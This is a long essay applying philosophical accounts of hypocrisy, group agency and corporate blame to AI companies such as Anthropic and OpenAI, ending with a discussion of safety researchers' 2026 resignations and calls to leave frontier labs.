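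Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the industries these scholars study. Nestlé gave itself about five years to change its palm oil sourcing, and the forests lost in the meantime were a serious but limited harm. An AI developer releases several generations of models in five years, and one of them could cause the catastrophe the company warned about before the company lives up to its ideals.

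Defenders of aspirational talk can reply that their tolerance was always conditional. *Timely hypocrisy* proposes that critics put up with a gap between talk and action for now, provided the company documents its progress, including the steps that went wrong, and the two sides negotiate how long is reasonable. Fairfax wants outsiders to keep monitoring companies and to escalate if nothing improves.

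For an AI company, such a bargain would need a named person responsible for meeting it and a deadline, so that everyone can tell when the company is putting off what it said it aspired to do. Fairfax recommends spelling out the duties of officers and employees and having the board oversee them. She cites a poll suggesting that most companies with public climate commitments don't track their own goals.

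Insiders must also be free to say that the company is falling short of its stated aims, since outsiders often can't tell. *Discursive Closure and Discursive Openings in Sustainability* calls this freedom a "license to critique", which invites people to challenge a program instead of treating it as settled. Companies may find such criticism uncomfortable. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high ideals raised employees' moral expectations, which helps explain why even committed companies are accused of hypocrisy. Nondisclosure agreements like those that limited Ali and colleagues' interviews would also make it harder for insiders to speak up.

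Deadlines fit poorly with the theory, because Christensen and his co-authors worry that fixed targets tie a company to an outdated understanding of a problem. For example, an AI company might learn that a test it promised to run by June is useless. It should then be able to replace the test, but the person responsible should have to explain the change publicly before June, and the staff who run the tests should be free to disagree in public.

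## The case that a corporation can be a hypocrite in the moral sense

Fairfax and Critch judge corporate hypocrisy mainly by its effects. But a company's hypocrisy could be wrong even if it led to better laws, just as a lie can be wrong even if it benefits the person who believes it. Blaming a company for hypocrisy requires an explanation of what is wrong with hypocrisy, and a reason to think that a company, and not just the people in it, can be at fault.

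### What makes hypocrisy a fault

An alcoholic father who scolds his children for drinking heavily condemns what he does himself, but most people wouldn't think worse of him for it. Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, uses such a case to show that someone can be called a hypocrite in everyday speech for this kind of inconsistency without being morally at fault for it. Philosophers disagree about what hypocrisy in the moral sense requires beyond inconsistency.

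On one view, hypocrisy is deception about one's values. Molière's Tartuffe pretends to be devout to rise socially and seduce his benefactor's wife, and he scolds others for breaking religious rules that mean nothing to him. An AI company would resemble Tartuffe if its leaders warned about the danger of AI to impress regulators but privately thought it was nonsense.

But some hypocrites mean what they say. In the Bible, King David is furious when the prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb. David has slept with a married woman and had her husband killed. His anger is real, but he hasn't applied the rule to himself. The philosophers Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller build their account on cases like this. They think people are hypocritical about a moral rule if they are to blame for breaking it and, without a good reason, tend to blame others but not themselves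 for breaking it. They think this is wrong because morality is impartial and hypocrites treat themselves as exempt.

*The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* objects that this definition leaves out Tartuffe, who feels no indignation and so only pretends to blame anyone. The definition also leaves out some people who do blame themselves. Ted Haggard, an American preacher, publicly supported a ban on same-sex marriage while secretly seeing a male escort. Even if he had bitterly reproached himself in private, he would still seem to be a hypocrite.

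The paper therefore proposes that hypocrites are people who are responsible for failing to live up to some norm or ideal, tend to present themselves as committed to it, and are unwilling, without good reason, to accept blame from others for the failure. Accepting blame means submitting to it, not just privately agreeing that one deserves it. The exception for good reasons means that someone like Hans, an imaginary customs official in Nazi Germany who praises Nazi ideals in public and secretly gives visas to Jews, isn't a hypocrite. Hans hides what he does because exposure would stop him from helping people.

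Shea's account is narrower. She thinks hypocrites spare themselves the pain of blame they believe they deserve, while blaming others for similar conduct. People can do this by hiding what they did, or by persuading themselves that their own case is different. Her example of self-persuasion is Dave, who resents his girlfriend's lies but tells her similar ones. When she catches him, he reasons that lying to her is different because she overreacts and he doesn't. Shea's test is what Dave would do if his excuse also applied to his girlfriend's lies. If he would just find another excuse, he is rationalizing.

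The test applies well to Amodei's argument that a careful company in the lead can move others toward safer practice. He treats Anthropic's development of powerful AI differently from a careless rival's, and the difference may be real. His argument would look more like Dave's if Anthropic found a new reason to stay ahead every time a rival met its standards. Anthropic could answer this suspicion by publishing what a rival would have to do for Anthropic to accept its lead.

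A third answer is that hypocrites lack the commitment they profess, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. People can profess a value out of habit or politeness without noticing that it doesn't affect their decisions. This is particularly easy in a company, where one department may write the statement of values and others make the decisions.

Weakness of will is different from all of these. A person who sincerely resolves to stop smoking and then has a cigarette hasn't deceived anyone, claimed a special exemption or lacked the commitment. *Weakness of Political Will* (2024) extends the idea to governments and other groups. In *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit uses Plato's comparison between a city and a soul to explain how self-control fails. An AI company's board would be weak in this sense if it sincerely resolved to delay a model but gave in when a competitor launched.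 If it then denied ever having had a reason to delay, it would be moving toward hypocrisy, because it would be avoiding blame for the failure.

A change of mind isn't hypocrisy either, because the person no longer holds the old view. An adult who was thoughtless as a teenager can criticize thoughtlessness without being a hypocrite. Anthropic's support for stronger rules in 2026 isn't hypocritical just because it asked California to weaken a bill in 2024. But *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* treats recent, frequent or serious failures as evidence about a person's present attitudes, and a company that changes its mind whenever a promise is about to hurt its interests gives its critics such evidence.

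### Companies as agents

All these accounts describe people. The argument that they can also describe companies goes back to the philosopher Peter French, who claimed in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that corporations have their own intentions. He pointed to what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of an organizational chart and rules that determine when decisions by the people on it count as the corporation's. If directors follow the rules and vote to close a factory, the corporation has decided to close it, but if a manager burns the factory down in a rage, the corporation has not decided to destroy it.

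Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more general theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They think an agent is anything that has goals, forms a picture of its surroundings and reliably uses that picture to pursue its goals. Even a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright qualifies if it can handle bottles of different shapes in different places.

Not every group that acts together is a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. Nothing about them as a group settles what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and its members go along with the results. They have to do so knowingly but not necessarily gladly, so someone who takes a job only to avoid starving can still be part of a group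 agent.

This doesn't yet show that a company has views of its own, because its decisions might just be the sum of its members' views. Pettit's main argument against that possibility is that adding up members' views can produce a set of views that contradicts itself.

### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose three directors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to decide whether to release an AI model. They agree that the company should release it only if it is safe enough and the benefits justify a release. They vote on each condition and then on the release.

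| | Safe enough? | Worth it? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben votes against release because he doesn't think the model is worth releasing, and Chloe because she doesn't think it is safe enough. But by majority vote, the company holds that the model is safe enough, that it is worth releasing, and that the company shouldn't release it. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

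The same pattern can produce a gap closer to the one critics see in AI companies. Suppose the company's policy is to delay a model if it is dangerous and a delay would make it safer. Ana thinks both are true and votes to delay. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but that a delay wouldn't help. Chloe thinks a delay would make the model safer, as it would almost any model, but that the model isn't dangerous. The company now officially believes that its model is dangerous and that a delay would help, but it launches the model because only Ana voted to delay. To outsiders, the company appears to be ignoring its own warning, even though each director voted according to their own beliefs.

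The directors may not have noticed the contradiction, so this isn't hypocrisy yet. Once somebody reads out the results, they have to decide how to resolve it. Pettit suggests that groups check each vote against earlier ones and revise something if they conflict. In the original example, the board could declare the model unsafe, declare the release not worth it, do both, or release the model after all. Each option commits the company to at least one answer that most of its directors voted against. If it keeps its first two answers and releases the model, two of its three directors will think the release is a mistake.

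In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with stated purposes will face the problem of inconsistent positions and has to impose consistency on the group as a whole, so its views can differ from its members' views. This matters for hypocrisy because a company that can notice and resolve a conflict between its positions is more than a collection of inconsistent outputs, and it may be to blame if it sees the conflict and leaves it alone.

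The example depends on separate votes on the premises, which a real board might never hold. It also has little bearing on a company in which one person decides everything. Pettit accepts that a group under a dictator may be no more than an individual with many helpers. A founder with complete control could therefore be a hypocrite without the company being one.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, describe a more ordinary way for a company's commitments to differ from those of its members. They imagine Acme, a chemicals manufacturer that wants to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. If the two goals conflict, directors who personally love the environment may still vote to drop the environmental goal, because their job is to reason from Acme's priorities, and Acme puts profit first. Subordinates may also remove a greener option before the proposal reaches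 the directors. Similarly, an AI company's directors might prefer longer safety tests but be offered only two early launch dates.

### Whose mind changed?

A company with its own commitments can also make statements about them. Pettit distinguishes between reporting, avowing and pledging an attitude by the excuses each leaves available. People who merely report an intention and then don't act on it can say that they misread their own mind or that they have since changed it. If they avowed the intention, they can say only that they changed their mind, and if they pledged it, they can use neither excuse.

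Pettit argues that a group's official statements about its attitudes are always at least avowals. A spokesperson can't misread the group's attitudes, because the members have agreed to be guided by what the spokesperson says. An AI company therefore can't excuse a broken policy by saying it misread its own intentions. It can say that it changed its mind, unless it made a pledge.

The difference between stating an intention and making a pledge matters for safety frameworks, which companies revise. If a company says from the start that it may change its framework, it has stated an intention and can revise it openly. If it asked customers, recruits or a government to rely on a particular safeguard whatever happened, it has come much closer to making a pledge, and publishing a new version isn't an adequate excuse for dropping that safeguard. Many disputes about broken promises in AI are partly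 about whether the company stated an intention or made a pledge.

Pettit's account also makes it hard to see how a company could pretend to value safety, because if its official statements give it its attitudes, a company that says it values safety does value it. But a statement probably has this power only if members treat it as guidance, and engineers may have no reason to think that an essay written for senators is meant to guide their work. Björnsson and Hess likewise count something as a company's commitment only if it is in a position to govern what the company does. So a company that doesn't act on a statement may have broken a commitment, which is compatible with weakness of will, or it may never have had one, which suggests insincerity.

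### Rozeboom's test of sincerity

Rozeboom (2025), in *Corporate Sincerity*, proposes that a company is sincere if it intends others to take a statement or action as expressing certain values, and if those values, as they operate in practice, guide that statement or action. This test doesn't require looking for a feeling inside the company.

One of Rozeboom's examples is Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft stores that asked for an exemption from a law requiring it to help pay for certain contraceptives for its employees. It said the requirement conflicted with its biblical principles. Critics pointed out that it had smuggled historical artifacts out of Iraq for nearly a decade, although the Bible forbids theft. Supporters replied that it gives to religious charities and closes its stores on Sundays. Sunday closing is fairly good evidence that the company is committed to its principles,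 because it presumably loses sales every week.

Starbucks is another example. It lobbied the US Senate to pass a law protecting same-sex marriage, but it also sells expensive drinks for Pride Month, and critics accuse it of neglecting the needs of its part-time LGBTQ employees. In both cases, people look at what a company does elsewhere to judge whether it means what it says.

One test of whether an AI company puts safety first, as it says, is whether safety work gets money and computing power that sales alone wouldn't justify, and keeps them in a bad quarter. Spending that customers would insist on anyway is weak evidence of the company's values. A better test is whether a warning from safety staff has ever changed when or how the company released a model, and whether records from the time give the danger as the reason. Anthropic's six-week delay counts in its favor if Amodei's account is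 accurate, though the company postponed the start of training, not a release.

Promotions may be the most revealing, because companies rarely design them for outsiders to see. If a company promotes managers who launch on time but not those who stop a launch over a safety problem, staff will quickly learn which value counts. Ali and colleagues' finding that technology companies rewarded staff for revenue and user numbers is a bad sign, although most of their interviews were not about frontier developers.

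A company could do well on all of these questions and still make an insincere statement. Rozeboom's test is whether the professed values guided the statement itself. An AI company with an excellent safety team might publish an essay about the dangers of AI only because its share sale was approaching. So it would also help to know who asked for the essay and why, and whether the company says the same thing to audiences that don't want to hear it. Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic risks in its prospectus, which is some evidence of sincerity, but the law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks there.

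A company can pass the test with mixed motives. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom argues that a company can care about profit and still deserve credit for doing the right thing, as long as concern for other people also directly shapes its decisions. He compares two people who help someone in need. Carey cares about the person, while Charity just likes helping, the way someone else might like baking. Both do the right thing, but Carey deserves more credit.

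Rozeboom thinks a company's decision-making procedures can fill the role of Carey's concern even if the company feels nothing. At an AI company, one release procedure might require staff to estimate how many people a model could hurt, and let them stop the release based on the answer. Another might require them to consider only how bad it would look if the model hurt someone. The two procedures would often lead to the same decision, but they would lead to different ones when the harm was unlikely to become public. Rozeboom takes no position on how many real companies have procedures of the first kind.

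### Guilt without feelings

If hypocrites are people who unjustifiably refuse to accept blame, then a company can be a hypocrite only if it can accept blame. Companies presumably can't feel guilt, which accepting blame may seem to require, but Björnsson and Hess reply that guilt matters for responsibility because of what it does. It makes people attend to the wrong they did, compensate the victims and change their ways, and it does so directly, not just because an apology would be good for their reputation.

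They return to Acme to show how a company could do the same. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. A quick investigation suggests the accusation is true, and Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of dealing with the pollution. Some employees also become more careful without anyone telling them to, and their colleagues encourage it, so caution gradually becomes normal at Acme.

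None of this requires any employee to feel guilty. They might all think the accusation was false and still carry out the policy of compensating victims. Björnsson and Hess add that Acme needn't be acting to protect its image. It may have adopted the policy partly for that reason, but it now follows the policy because it takes itself to be responsible. They compare this with human guilt, which may also have evolved because it was useful.

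One objection is that guilt is supposed to hurt. Björnsson and Hess don't think pain is necessary, but they suggest that companies have something comparable. An organization that decides to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and it wants to avoid this disruption. Their suggestion matters especially for Shea's account, which defines hypocrisy in terms of avoiding a kind of pain. If disruption isn't enough like pain, a company can't have the vice she describes, though it could still be a hypocrite on an account that depends only on whether it accepts blame.

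Björnsson and Hess argue that if companies can have their own beliefs and goals, they can also have something close enough to guilt. They admit that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the idea that companies have beliefs at all. Their evidence is mainly an invented story, which shows that a company could work like this, and they say that not every company has the necessary mechanisms.

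Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, begin with how people treat companies. In April 2017, security officers dragged David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, off a United Airlines flight and seriously injured him. The airline first tried to blame Dao, which set off a surge of hostile comments and boycott threats. Morrison and colleagues find it striking that the denial of responsibility provoked so much anger, since such anger makes sense only if a company can take responsibility.

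Morrison and colleagues argue that a company counts as a moral agent only if people can form attitudes such as resentment toward it, expressing those attitudes can start a dialogue with it, and it can recognize that others have the authority to make demands of it. Dialogue alone isn't enough, because psychopaths can talk about moral demands without being moved by them. Morrison and colleagues leave open whether actual companies meet these conditions. A company whose press office answers every complaint, but whose managers never hear about any of them, would be a doubtful case.

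### Managing constituencies and deserving blame

An AI company may be managing rival constituencies and also acting hypocritically. Lipson withholds blame where no single actor is behind both the words and the deeds, but if group agency is possible, the company itself may be that actor. Pressure from rival constituencies explains how the gap between words and deeds arose, and one can then ask whether the company noticed the gap and what it did about it.

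Two companies might both tell legislators that AI development should slow down and tell investors that it will speed up. At the first, separate teams write the two documents, and nobody compares them until a journalist does. The company then corrects one and explains why. At the second, the board reads both documents, sees that they will give opposite impressions, and approves them because each will please its audience. Brunsson's theory describes both companies equally well, but only the second clearly uses the separate documents to mislead people, although the first may have been careless.

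Managing constituencies can also be innocent. A company may talk mostly about revenue to investors and mostly about danger to regulators because each group asked about that subject, and both accounts may be true. The practice becomes a moral matter when one group relies on a commitment the company doesn't have, or when the company condemns its rivals for something it excuses in itself.

The commitment account also distinguishes the two by how a company responds once critics point out the gap. A company that admits the inconsistency and accepts blame for it isn't a hypocrite on that account, even if it hasn't yet closed the gap. Amodei's concession that there is "a real tension" in Anthropic's position partly meets that standard. But conceding a tension is easier than accepting blame, which might mean letting outsiders decide whether the company's explanation is good enough.

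### From "could have" to "is to blame"

An AI company that could have made sure its statements matched its conduct, but didn't, isn't necessarily to blame.

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and can act on its judgment. A large AI company plausibly meets all three conditions. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model is a morally significant choice, the company employs people who can assess the danger, and its board can order a delay. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit similarly argues that corporations can take part in conversation as agents, and that agents that can do so are fit to be held responsible.

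A company can be fit to be held responsible without being at fault. Morrison and colleagues distinguish exemptions, which apply to those who aren't capable of responsibility, from excuses, which apply to capable agents in particular circumstances. Showing that companies are group agents removes an exemption, but any of the excuses could still apply. For example, a company may not have known that its statement was false, or competitors may have left it with no reasonable alternative, as AI companies often say.

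Ignorance is a poor excuse if the company had the relevant information and didn't use it. Shea argues that people like Dave are to blame for not looking at the evidence, available to them, that their behavior is no better than anyone else's. Similarly, an AI company with an internal report that contradicts its public claims can't excuse itself by saying that nobody compared the two.

A company with no procedure for comparing its statements with its practice is harder to blame, since it may be unable to notice the gap. But Björnsson and Hess observe that a company can often acquire the mechanisms it lacks by hiring people to oversee ethics and giving them a say in its decisions. A person without a conscience would find it harder to acquire one. Once critics have repeatedly pointed out a gap, as they have with Anthropic and OpenAI, a company can be at fault for still having nobody to make the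 comparison.

Usefulness is a worse argument for blaming companies, because resenting someone can be useful even if they don't deserve it. Public anger may well push a company to improve, and Björnsson and Hess mention this as a strategic reason to express indignation even at companies whose moral capacities are deficient. But Morrison and colleagues, following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, warn against such reasons of the wrong kind. Pettit points out that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does, or none does anything as bad. If nobody else would answer for a disaster, that is a good reason to want a company to hold responsible, but it isn't evidence that the company was at fault.

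Insincerity alone may also call for a response milder than blame. Suppose a company delays a dangerous model only because it fears for its share price. It has done the right thing, and nobody has a complaint about the delay. On Rozeboom's view, it doesn't deserve the gratitude and trust it would have earned by acting out of concern for the people at risk. Blame becomes appropriate if the company also told the public that it acted out of concern for them, and people relied on this claim when deciding how closely to watch the company.

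There is stronger public evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are capable of responsibility than that they are to blame. Both companies adopt policies, revise them and answer criticism in their own name. Judging whether they were sincere largely requires internal records, such as those showing what their boards knew when they approved a statement and why they went ahead with a release.

Blaming a company doesn't excuse the people who run it. Björnsson and Hess compare this to hiring someone to do a job, where both parties may be responsible for what was done. An executive can be to blame for approving a misleading statement, and the company for continuing to benefit from it after the executive leaves.

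## The case that only people can be hypocrites

Some philosophers think that a company can't be a hypocrite, so only the people who run it can be to blame. If they are right, "this AI company is hypocritical" is either false or a loose way of talking about someone who works there.

### No mind to hold a belief

A hypocrite like Tartuffe professes one thing and believes another, which requires a mind. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) lists Manuel Velasquez, David Rönnegard and Amy Sepinwall among the philosophers who argue that companies can't be agents because they lack the necessary mental states. On this view, each director who approves a warning about AI may or may not believe it, but the company has no belief of its own, so it can't fake one.

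*Zombies Incorporated* similarly argues that companies don't have a psychology like ours, because if they did, we would owe them an important kind of moral concern, and we don't. For example, if companies were agents like us, a principle that gives a vote to everyone affected by a government would give them one too, which most people would find absurd. The paper compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but experience nothing.

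If companies have no beliefs, they can't be sincere either. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore couldn't consistently use this argument against their critics while claiming to care about safety.

Philosophers such as Pettit would reply that anything that functions as a belief is a belief. On this view, if a company records that its model is dangerous and uses that record to decide what to spend on safeguards, it believes the model is dangerous, whether or not it experiences anything. The argument about moral concern doesn't refute this, because it shows only that companies aren't the same kind of agent as humans.

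Lacking these experiences would keep an organization from having the vice Shea describes, which involves avoiding pain, but not from refusing blame, which is central to the commitment account of hypocrisy.

### Intentions are not enough

Lampert, in *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, grants that a company has intentions of its own but denies that this makes it a moral agent. Lampert borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A small fire under an apple tree in late fall can trick the tree into "thinking" that spring has come, and it blossoms. Talking as if the tree had beliefs helps explain what it does, but nobody would blame it for blossoming early.

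Being rational isn't enough for responsibility either. A board can adopt rules that keep its votes consistent, but a chess computer follows consistent rules too. Lampert doesn't think adding moral rules would help, because a robot programmed never to do wrong still wouldn't be regulating its own conduct. Lampert thinks responsibility requires features of persons, such as self-awareness, that companies lack. On this view, an AI company couldn't be a hypocrite even if it intended both to warn about AI and to build it.

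De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, sets a lower standard. A group is morally competent if it can grasp moral reasons, connect them to the evidence it has, and control its aims and actions accordingly. A company could do this if, for instance, a junior employee who notices a danger can alert people with the power to act on it. Unlike Lampert's robot, such a company can rewrite its own rules when someone shows they are wrong.

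Lampert could answer that the employees do all the moral thinking. Someone who buys a house through an estate agent has still bought it, and some philosophers argue that a company similarly acts through its staff. But the buyer is a person with moral duties, and Lampert thinks the company isn't. It would be a fallacy to infer that a company's action is wrong just because it consists of wrong actions by people.

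De Haan's definition is probably more useful for judging AI companies, because it distinguishes those that can take in a moral complaint from those that can't. But it may be too broad. Lampert objects that any definition of rational agency loose enough to include companies would also include computers. Some AI models can now discuss moral reasons and adjust what they do, so someone who blames Anthropic on these grounds may also have to consider blaming Claude.

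### Who belongs to the company

Strudler accepts that some groups are agents but doubts that a large company is one of them. At Volkswagen, engineers directed by management built devices that made diesel cars look cleaner in emissions tests. Most employees were installing windshields or serving lunch and knew nothing about the devices. Strudler compares these employees to the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to head south, and one turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. It would be odd to say that everyone on board turned the ship.

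Pettit answers that employees commit themselves to living up to what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler thinks they commit to much less. A Volkswagen electrician agrees to take orders about wiring, not to endorse whatever the executives do. If "the company" just means its managers, blaming the company adds nothing to blaming them. Calling an AI company hypocritical would then mean calling its leaders hypocritical.

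The comparison fits a secret fraud better than a public gap between words and actions. Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI can read the company's warnings and knows that it is training new models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But most of those who signed don't decide what their employers build or say, even though they know about both.

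Strudler allows that small groups within a company may be agents, so his argument leaves room for a hypocritical board. The argument is weaker when every director who approved a promise has since retired. Somebody still has to keep the promise or answer for breaking it, and the obvious candidate is the company.

### A useful fiction

*Zombies Incorporated* concludes that we have practical reasons to hold companies responsible even though they only mimic agents. Doing so would partly be a bluff, but it might help companies do better. On this view, calling an AI company hypocritical could be worthwhile even if it isn't true.

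Lampert doubts that blaming companies is even useful. One defender of the practice argued that it can't be unfair to companies, because they aren't persons with a right to fair treatment. Lampert replies that the same is true of hurricanes. Punishment also tends to reach the wrong people. A court can't imprison a company, and a fine may hurt shareholders, customers or workers who are laid off. Lampert suspects that moral appeals to companies became popular because governments stopped revoking the charters of companies that harmed the public, but doesn't claim to have proved this. Lampert would rather restore legal and political control over companies than appeal to a conscience they don't have.

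The hurricane comparison goes too far, because companies do respond to criticism. But critics who call a company a hypocrite while believing that no company can be one are bluffing. They profess something they don't believe, which is what they accuse the company of doing. It would be more honest to say that the company's statements misled people and to name the leaders who should answer for them.

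### When nobody spoke falsely

If only people can be hypocrites, a company might mislead the public and leave nobody to blame. According to de Haan, this worry is the main argument for corporate responsibility, because every member of a group may have a good excuse for their part in a wrong even though the group has none. For example, if separate teams write to legislators and investors and nobody compares the documents, the public can get a false impression of how cautious the company is, even though nobody wrote anything they thought was false.

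Sceptics can reasonably answer that people can be at fault for carelessness as well as for lying. Someone decided that nobody needed to compare the documents, or never considered it although it was their job. Fairfax describes a director's duty to stay informed, and it seems right to call a director who neglected that duty negligent rather than hypocritical. If everyone took reasonable care, a sceptic can accept that nobody is to blame and still want the company to correct the record and compensate anyone it harmed.

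De Haan raises a harder problem for people who want to blame the company itself. A company can reorganize so that moral objections no longer reach its decision-makers, and it would then lack the competence that blame requires. De Haan responds by tracing the blame back to the decision to reorganize. Unlike a person who has permanently lost their judgment, a company can always restore its procedures and then answer for what it did in the meantime. So an AI company that stopped inviting safety staff to launch meetings couldn't later excuse itself by saying that nobody at the meeting had mentioned the danger.

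### The chief executive

If only a person can be a hypocrite, the obvious candidate is the chief executive who warns about AI while the company builds it. That executive may be sincere, may be speaking for the company, or may not believe the warning.

A chief executive who sincerely gives a warning isn't lying if colleagues act against it. A researcher whose colleagues did the same would have a good excuse, but a chief executive can usually give orders. A chief executive who knows what the company is doing and could stop it, but doesn't, may be weak-willed, may have a reason worth stating, or may be making the kind of exception for themselves that Fritz and Miller call hypocritical.

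A chief executive may instead speak as the company's proxy, the way a lawyer speaks for a client. In *Putting Standing to Work*, Fritz and Miller (2026) discuss the related case of supervisors who blame employees for breaking a rule that the supervisors also break. They suggest that such supervisors may have no right to do so as individuals, but may have it because of their role, or because they act as proxies for an organization that has it. By the same reasoning, a chief executive's personal record needn't undermine a company's request that its rivals slow down, but the company's own record could, even if the chief executive's were spotless.

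Fritz and Miller point out that the proxy explanation relies on contentious claims about corporate responsibility. If a company has no views, a proxy can only express the views of the people who approved the text. An executive who writes "I believe" can no longer argue that they spoke only for the company. Amodei and Altman signed many of their warnings, which makes that argument harder for them to use.

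A chief executive who doesn't believe the warning is simply Tartuffe with a company, and is a hypocrite whatever philosophers decide about corporations.

Private messages from the time of the speech would be the best evidence that the executive did not believe it, especially if they showed the executive telling friends or investors that the danger was exaggerated. Drafts and approval records could show whether the executive was stating a position that the board had settled. If the executive gave an order after the speech, records of what happened to it could show whether colleagues had ignored a sincere executive.

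A little public evidence already counts against disbelief. Alexander points out that some leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. Marks works for some of those senior people, so his testimony is friendly, though it hardly flatters them.

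Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, doubts that the chief executives of AI companies believe they are free to stop. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls Altman telling the United Nations Security Council that "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replies that the chief executives are not acting like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". They could lack that belief and still fear AI as much as they say. Altman may also have meant that governments can choose together, which doesn't imply that OpenAI can choose alone.

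### How responsible people make up an irresponsible company

An employee who fears the next model may expect that refusing to work on it would achieve very little, because the company would lose a few weeks and hire someone less worried. If a hundred employees reason this way, they will all keep working on a model they would rather delay. They could delay it by refusing together, but each would have to trust the others to join in. They may not know how many colleagues agree with them, though an open letter is one way to find out.

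Recruitment can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. The people most afraid of AI turn down jobs at these companies or leave them, so those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with the work.

Staying at an AI company doesn't by itself make a worried employee a hypocrite. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone who says this in public isn't pretending that the problem is under control. An employee would come closer to hypocrisy by condemning rivals for racing while excusing their own employer without examining the excuse. Bengio knows how tempting such excuses are, having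 played down the danger for years, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing the work.

Employees who object are often unwelcome in an organization that depends on a gap between talk and action. They know its practice better than any journalist does, so their complaints do more damage if they leak. Their managers may also find it naive to demand that the company do what it says, because it would lose the support of investors or customers if it did. Some critics then turn cynical and conclude that the leaders never meant what they said. Cynics seldom ask for anything specific because they don't expect to get it, so the gap they complain about remains. Critics who ask for one specific power are harder to dismiss as naive, and they give the company something it could grant. One such power is the authority to delay a launch, which ethics staff in the interview studies lacked.

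Outsiders can't easily judge how AI companies treat their critics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals could have been retaliation or an ordinary response to a leak. While still working at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what a departing colleague had said about the company.

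### The resignations of 2026

That colleague was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon resigned in September 2026 and posted that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

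Coxon attributed OpenAI's conduct to staff who "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, Coxon wrote, understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, an outsider could see much the same gap between words and actions at both companies and wrongly assume it had the same cause.

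Stanciuc stresses that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it operates under, and concludes that the case exposes "not hypocrisy but a trap". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to leave. This is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but it doesn't show that the colleagues who kept their shares are insincere.

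Neither company immediately answered Fortune's questions. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In the week of the resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes Robinson as the person behind the safety reports for a dozen launches, so Robinson had helped produce what the company said about safety. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that the problem is OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's method of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees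 periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This doesn't answer the criticism, because Robinson had already said that OpenAI improves its safeguards and argued that improving them after each failure isn't good enough.

On 8 October, Bengio urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and he tells readers that it needs "people like you".

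Whether leaving helps depends partly on who replaces the employee. If the most cautious employees left and less cautious people replaced them, a company would face less pressure from its own staff to be careful, and might close the gap between its words and conduct by dropping the warnings. But staff have influence partly because they might leave, and nobody will take that possibility seriously if no one ever does. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, which grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. After many resignations, another would probably attract less notice.

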